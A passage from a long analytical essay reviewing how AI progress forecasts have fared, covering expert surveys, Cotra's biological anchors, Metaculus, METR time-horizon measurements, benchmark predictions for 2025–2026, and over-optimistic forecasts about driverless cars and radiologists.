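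*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the old pattern as a known weakness of expert surveys and calls it "moving horizon" bias, but warns that the data behind it is limited. The AI Impacts series is better data, and it contradicts the pattern. This is easy to miss from the last two surveys alone, because their answers of 24 and 18 years both fall inside the familiar window of 15 to 25 years, while the answers in 2016 and 2022 were well outside it.

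The new date may still be wrong. Researchers changed their forecast by 13 years in 16 months, so either they were badly wrong before or they overreacted afterwards, and a survey cannot show which.

### Tasks and occupations

The dates given for full automation are much later and much less stable than those given for HLMI. The expected date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023.

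In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for HLMI and another 774 gave dates for full automation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. The gap between their dates must therefore come mainly from how people understood the questions.

There are several possible explanations:

- "Task" may bring to mind something done at a computer, while "occupation" includes physical work such as surgery. On this reading, the gap is mostly a forecast about robots.
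- A task sounds narrow and well specified. Jobs include vaguer duties, such as noticing what needs doing and deciding whether it is worth the trouble.
- The examples that came first may have set the scale. People asked about HLMI had just considered particular tasks, nearly all of which the 2023 sample expected within ten years. People asked about occupations had just had to name one that they thought would be among the last to go.
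- Some people may have answered when companies would replace workers, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.
- The HLMI question's assumption of undisturbed science probably matters least, because few respondents can have expected a disruption lasting half a century.

Asking people to name one of the last jobs to be automated seems particularly likely to have produced late answers, because they had to picture the hardest case just before giving a date for all cases. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people both questions in different orders.

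Respondents who started from fixed years gave probabilities for dates no more than 50 years ahead. A date of 2116 was 93 years ahead in 2023, so for these respondents it depends on extending the fitted curves far beyond their answers. The curves also rise towards 100%, which treats every respondent as certain that full automation will eventually happen.

Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and extending that rate. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because researchers were describing progress only in their own areas, such as computer vision. Adamczewski combined the answers to the HLMI and full-automation questions and got 2073.

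### Milestones that came early

The surveys also cover particular tasks, and some of those forecasts can be checked. In 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python code from a description and a few examples around 2027. GPT-4 solved 67% of the short Python problems in HumanEval in March 2023. It is arguable whether that met the survey's wording, but models could clearly do such work well before 2027.

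Respondents' forecasts for most tasks changed surprisingly little after ChatGPT was released. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average between 2022 and 2023, and for 11 of them it moved later. Forecasts for a few tasks changed a great deal. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for a machine that could write a *New York Times* bestseller fell by more than half, which moved the expected date to around 2030. Researchers brought HLMI forward by 13 years while hardly changing their dates for most of the steps towards it, so they had probably never connected the two.

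In the longer comparison, respondents to subsequent surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and earlier dates for only three. This is partly an artefact, because AI Impacts kept tasks in the survey whether or not a machine had already done them, and the method cannot produce a date in the past. A task forecast for 2021 and achieved in 2020 would therefore get a date of 2022 or later in the next survey and count as a delay.

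### Cotra's biological anchors

Survey respondents rarely explain their dates. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive a date from measurable quantities. She estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report is usually called "biological anchors" because it uses comparisons with living brains to estimate how much computation the training might take.

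Her method had four steps.

1. **Compute needed.** A human brain does very roughly the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If training is more like evolution, and has to repeat the work of every ancestor's brain since the first neurons, the figure is about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which she got by asking how much data a neural network comparable to a brain would need.
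2. **Price.** She assumed that the cost of a given amount of computation would halve about every two and a half years.
3. **Spending.** She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of US economic output.
4. **Efficiency.** Better methods let developers reach the same result with less compute. She assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years, up to a limit.

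In round numbers, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. If the price halved twelve times by 2050, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer spending $500 billion, near the ceiling, could then buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. If better methods also halved the compute needed twelve times, this would be equivalent to about 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is far more than the lifetime estimate, far less than the evolution estimate, and around the middle of the range Cotra thought likely.

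She gave each anchor a probability distribution, weighted the distributions, and calculated the chance that a transformative system would be affordable by each year. The median was around 2050.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She had become more willing to count a system as transformative if it could automate AI research, even if it couldn't do everything else. She also thought developers might build such a system by training models on short tasks, which takes less compute. She did not change her estimate of the brain's computing power.

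Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in a December 2021 essay that called it "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and computers use operations so differently that the number a brain performs is almost no guide to the number a computer will need. An unforeseen method could make the required number far smaller, just as engineers did not need to match a bird's muscles to build an aeroplane. He pointed out that Hans Moravec had used the brain's processing power in 1988 to forecast human-level machines for about 2010. He also mocked the more recent forecast for giving a date thirty years ahead, as he said such forecasts usually do.

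Yudkowsky was right that comparisons with the brain could not produce a precise date. Cotra's anchors spanned 17 orders of magnitude, so the result depended mostly on how she weighted them, which was a matter of judgement. She later moved her median by a decade without learning anything new about biology. But to use the method, she had to state what she believed about prices, spending and efficiency, so other people could dispute each part. The method also gave a date about ten years earlier than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2022. The two events differ, so the comparison is loose, but both she and the researchers later moved their dates earlier.

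### Metaculus and the expert panel

Since 2020, Metaculus has run two public questions on when general AI will arrive, and forecasters can change their answers at any time. The easier question requires a single "weakly general" system that can pass a modest version of the Turing test, interpret ambiguous pronouns, do well on a college entrance exam in mathematics and play an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can pass a much tougher Turing test, score high on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A judge could test whether a system meets either set of criteria, but nobody could check whether it can do "every task".

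In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus's harder question was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, it was 2031. On the easier question, forecasters moved from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts around that time were still giving nearly the same date as in 2016. The volunteers on Metaculus seem to have reacted faster to published results than the researchers who were producing them.

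The trend toward earlier dates then reversed for a while. During 2025, the median Metaculus forecast on the harder question moved about two years later, to around 2033.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which consists of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, gave a very different date in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel chose 2050, and the median superforecaster chose 2047.

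For that date, the institute defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as the human. The experts estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than its arrival. In giving the year, they assumed this would happen before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

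Without the assumption that the panel agrees before 2100, the date is later. With an 80% chance of agreement by 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Under the assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, so 62.5% falls at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

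The panel was asked 16 months after the last AI Impacts respondents, yet it gave a later date for a system that need not do any physical work. The question about agreement may explain part of the difference, and the mix of people may explain another part, because economists and machine-learning researchers have different reasons for doubt. The experts also disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 25% chance of AGI after 2065, even assuming that it arrives this century.

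### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the best-known reversal. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, has described a similar change. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying he once expected AI in "decades or centuries" but now thinks it might take only a few years.

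Forecasters revised their dates again in November 2026. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. It attributed most of the increase to help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects some of the reactions. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, now seemed likely in 2027 "after all".

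Cotra's "naively" is an important qualification, because she was describing what follows if a trend continues. She also asked for much more and much better evidence. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the published report, saying that competitors could use it, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

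The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the report led many readers to shorten their timelines but changed his own view only slightly, because he had already made his large changes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), he argued that anyone who needed a big correction must have been wrong beforehand. That criticism is fair only if they had access to the same evidence, and even METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

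Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, continued to argue after GPT-4 that language models would not lead to human-level AI, however large they became. Many researchers hold a milder form of this view. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers reported by Playtech, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% of the same group said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least some of those who thought a breakthrough was necessary must expect it soon.

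DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg hardly changed his forecast. He told the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 that he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he was still giving that date in 2023, when it was five years away.

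## How forecasts made after GPT-4 have fared

Forecasters who had seen GPT-4 predicted AI benchmark scores more accurately than those of 2021 and 2022, at least at first. Around the start of 2025, a group of people who follow AI closely forecast five benchmark scores for the end of that year and got most of them roughly right, though AI companies earned almost twice what the group expected. Several forecasts made for 2026 have already proved too low. The scenario *AI 2027*, however, predicted faster AI progress in 2025 than its authors later found.

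### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Three quarters put the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction above 10%, so they were not representative of the field.

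The table shows their median forecasts and the results, from Epoch AI's analysis. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
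| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and matching human experts gets 1. SWE-bench Verified asks for fixes to 500 real software problems, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld covers ordinary computer work, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

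The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI sees two likely causes in the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny.

On SWE-bench Verified the forecast was 7 points too high. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty problems were the cause, since it estimated that only 5% to 10% of problems had errors. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that always wrote correct code might therefore have scored only 84%. The forecast may have been too high because the forecasters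 didn't account for these faulty tests, rather than because they overestimated the models.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was also partly luck. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The median forecast also combines two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and reported that it scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. People who forecast before the announcement were about 30% below the eventual result, and those who forecast later were about 10% above it.

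The respondents judged their own uncertainty about benchmarks well. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of their 80% intervals contained the result. However, only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and the share for OSWorld may have been calculated before a correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. In 2021, by contrast, the results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals.

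Respondents' intervals for revenue were much too narrow. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8 times. By contrast, they overestimated public concern, partly because some expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people far more than they did.

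The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Many respondents had argued that models would not invent new kinds of threat, but they gave too little weight to the other way of meeting the criterion, helping someone with basic training create a known threat.

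### The expert panel and LiveCodeBench Pro

In November and December 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members put AGI at 2050, forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

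The error is real but smaller than it sounds, because the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts had in effect predicted two. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models combined. With so few problems, even a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly could still miss by 10 or 15 percentage points.

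### How METR measures time horizons

Many recent forecasts concern time horizons, which are measured in time rather than percentages. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) after finding that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model can do it.

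METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as fast as they can. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one slow attempt. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to check the task.

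Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and a program marks them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which in simple form is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which (*t*/*h*)^*k* equals one quarter.

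METR first estimated the time horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In the formula, those figures imply a *k* of about 0.58, a shallow curve on which the model would succeed on 43% of eight-hour tasks but fail 29% of one-hour tasks. The gap between the two horizons supports Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a measure based on 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems.

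A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, and their chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from outsiders, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, and who need longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are tidier than most work because a program has to be able to mark them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these faults and a small, unrepresentative group of human testers make the measure almost meaningless.

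That goes too far, at least for the trend, because if every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

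### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both easier tasks and plenty of harder ones that the model fails. It has few of the harder ones left. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

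Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

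### How the starting year changes the forecast

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster who knows the doubling time can extend the trend. METR's January figures give three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins. The table applies each to Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR had by then revised to 320 minutes.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
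|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend leads to tasks of less than two working weeks, and the fastest to tasks of about 40 weeks. Yet all three come from the same set of measurements. (METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth, but that is tiny next to the differences in the table.)

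Doubling times measured from later starting years rest on fewer models and depend more on the choice of tasks, so they aren't better simply because they are more recent. When METR changed its collection of tasks, the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Trends that begin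 in 2023 or 2024 include that easier growth, so they may exaggerate how fast the horizon will grow.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes the recent pace of progress to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very fast while it was a small part of total spending, but the post predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large part.

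In late April 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the expert panel had to predict the best figure by the end of the year. METR says the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, and extrapolating it gives 3.7, 5.8 or 11 hours, depending on which of the three doubling times is used. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, both slightly less than the slowest trend implies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. That was already above the public's median of 3 hours, with more than seven months left.

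In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report, made a bolder prediction that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling about every five months. She soon called her software forecasts much too conservative in a follow-up, *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Nobody may ever be able to score the January prediction properly, because those tasks can't measure a horizon as long as 24 hours.

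### *AI 2027* and its authors' dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve so fast that they far surpass people. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own numerical predictions from the scenario and found that the quantitative measures had moved more slowly during 2025 than predicted. One measure that scored badly was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. A reader commenting on the project's blog found this surprising, because the models had improved more in 2025 than the reader had expected.

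By late 2026, the software tasks AI could complete were much shorter than the scenario had forecast. Naam notes that the scenario's original chart had AI completing tasks by then that would take a person months. For comparison, he cites Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most capable models available, which is based on Anthropic's internal test scores. A working month is about 160 hours.

AI 2027 was not a median forecast for all of its co-authors, so the year in its title can mislead. Eli Lifland, for example, at one point had a median of about 2031 for AGI. The co-authors moved their dates later after publication, then earlier again during 2026.

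Their dates depend heavily on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up coding, and estimates of it vary widely. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, estimated that AI was making coding about twice as fast. His sources included a study measuring programmers' productivity, which suggested a speedup of as little as 1.04 times, and a survey of Anthropic's staff, which averaged four times. If uplift keeps growing exponentially, its starting value greatly affects the date when AI can do all the coding.

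People from the same organisation did well in the AI Digest survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer in 10th place out of 413, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Kokotajlo in 41st. They gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and lost most on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified, where they had expected too much progress. The high expectations that made their scenario too fast also helped them beat most other respondents.

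### Forecasts for 2026 so far

AI Digest ran its survey again in January 2026, and the results are not due until after the end of the year. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have bet on some of the same questions, including the year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. In April, the odds in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. In September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, the highest score would reach 171 by the end of December, so the traders' forecast may be slightly too high.

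In March, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had a median just under four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a similar figure, four months, for METR's original chart.

Cotra also made ten predictions about particular feats. Five were things she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five were harder versions with about a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten should come true by the end of December. She checked them in mid-August for Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026):

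- AI had played a Pokémon game to the end and solved the hardest problem at the mathematical olympiad. Both were among the easier five.
- A simple visual novel, also among the easier five, was probably within reach.
- On the harder list, AI had proved new theorems good enough for a leading journal, in her view, though perhaps could not have written the papers.
- AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. She could not tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party.

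That makes about four after seven and a half months. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. She had two AI models do much of the scoring, and their scores sometimes differed.

A narrower forecast, about how long a task a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, failed much faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the range is above the figure for 2028.

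### Hard benchmarks from launch to late 2026

Researchers have kept writing harder tests, but the new ones have not stayed difficult for long. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes early gains on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields. The best score rose from about 5% to about 25% within 2025. The three had to update their international safety report early because yearly publication was too slow to keep up.

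When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

People can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small game-like puzzles with no instructions. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models because they all get the same software for that test. A forecaster in March would have had to predict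 both how capable the model would be and which software it would be allowed to use, much as the MATH forecasters of 2021 had to allow for voting and written-out reasoning.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

None of this proves that progress was faster in 2026 than in the two years before. The best evidence that it wasn't comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra 13 months later. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 to 15 that Epoch AI gives as the trend since 2024. Marcus also cites a graph by Naam in which Claude Mythos Preview lies close to the index's trend, although the model looked like a leap on METR's chart.

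But this trend was already fast, since the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A forecaster who extended the 2020 to 2023 record would have guessed too low for 2026 even without further acceleration.

METR's study of Anthropic is the main evidence for a new acceleration. The company's own index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI's help with research, again with wide uncertainty. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so if METR is right, his forecast was also too low.

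The two findings can both be true because they describe different models. METR's data included three internal models, which Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* are better than any the public has seen. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could still show one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Naam's alternative explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up can double its own rate of progress without moving the frontier any faster.

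The cause is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. The redactions prevent outsiders from settling the question.

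Evidence from research work supports the fast view even less. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes inside Google. The task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. METR had always said that experts who know a project might need only a tenth of the time it lists for a task, but that explains only part of the difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

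The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a mid-2026 experiment by METR that also found modest abilities. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The test was hard because volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster, and the easy improvements were gone. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%. Each 1% had taken people roughly $2,500 worth of work. Stronger models have come out since.

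In November METR published new results on much longer tasks and on some that depend on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR had asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

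## Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts about AI have been far too optimistic, mostly those about practical use rather than test scores. Car companies promised fleets of driverless taxis that did not arrive on time, and in 2016 a leading researcher said people should stop training radiologists, who are still in demand. Usually the forecaster had seen a machine do one impressive thing and underestimated what else had to work before people could depend on it. Metaculus forecasters also overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers.

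### Driverless cars

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless service to the public in Austin until 2025. In the meantime, several companies promised driverless cars by specific dates.

| Date | Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Drivers still had to supervise the cars in 2018 |
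| August 2016 | Ford | Driverless taxis without steering wheels, in large numbers, in 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Postponed in 2019, abandoned in 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | A much smaller fleet, even in 2026 |
| April 2019 | Tesla | Over a million driverless taxis in 2020 | First passengers in 2025, with Tesla staff on board |

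The companies predicted the arrival of the first driverless taxis more accurately than they predicted when such taxis would be common. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, a year after General Motors' forecast date and before Ford's. By September 2026, the public could use Waymo in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, which total at least 3,600 cars, about a fifth of the number promised in 2018.

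In March 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Uber handles that many passenger trips in less than half an hour. But Waymo's weekly figure had doubled every six or seven months since May 2024, when it was only 50,000. Waymo has kept expanding, and Lambert (2026) describes the latest additions in October in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. However, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

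Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. Federal agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and police or firefighters in San Francisco occasionally have to deal with a stuck car. A taxi service has to cope with such situations every day, while the organisers of a demonstration can avoid them.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". A radiology resident writing in The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though Hinton allowed that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

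The longer deadline ran out in 2026, and radiologists are doing well. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is only one employer, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives radiologists' average salary as $571,000 in 2025.

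These figures don't show that AI is bad at reading scans. Radiologists interviewed by CNN attributed the demand to an ageing population and to doctors ordering more scans, and both could raise employment even if AI were taking over part of the work. Gans usefully separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which rested on more assumptions. The advice made sense only if reading images was most of the job, hospitals would let a machine do it alone, and demand didn't grow.

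The second condition has been hard to meet. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz explains in Smithsonian Magazine that even an AI system that reads certain images more reliably than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes a person would not. Someone therefore has to check many correct readings to find the rare wrong one.

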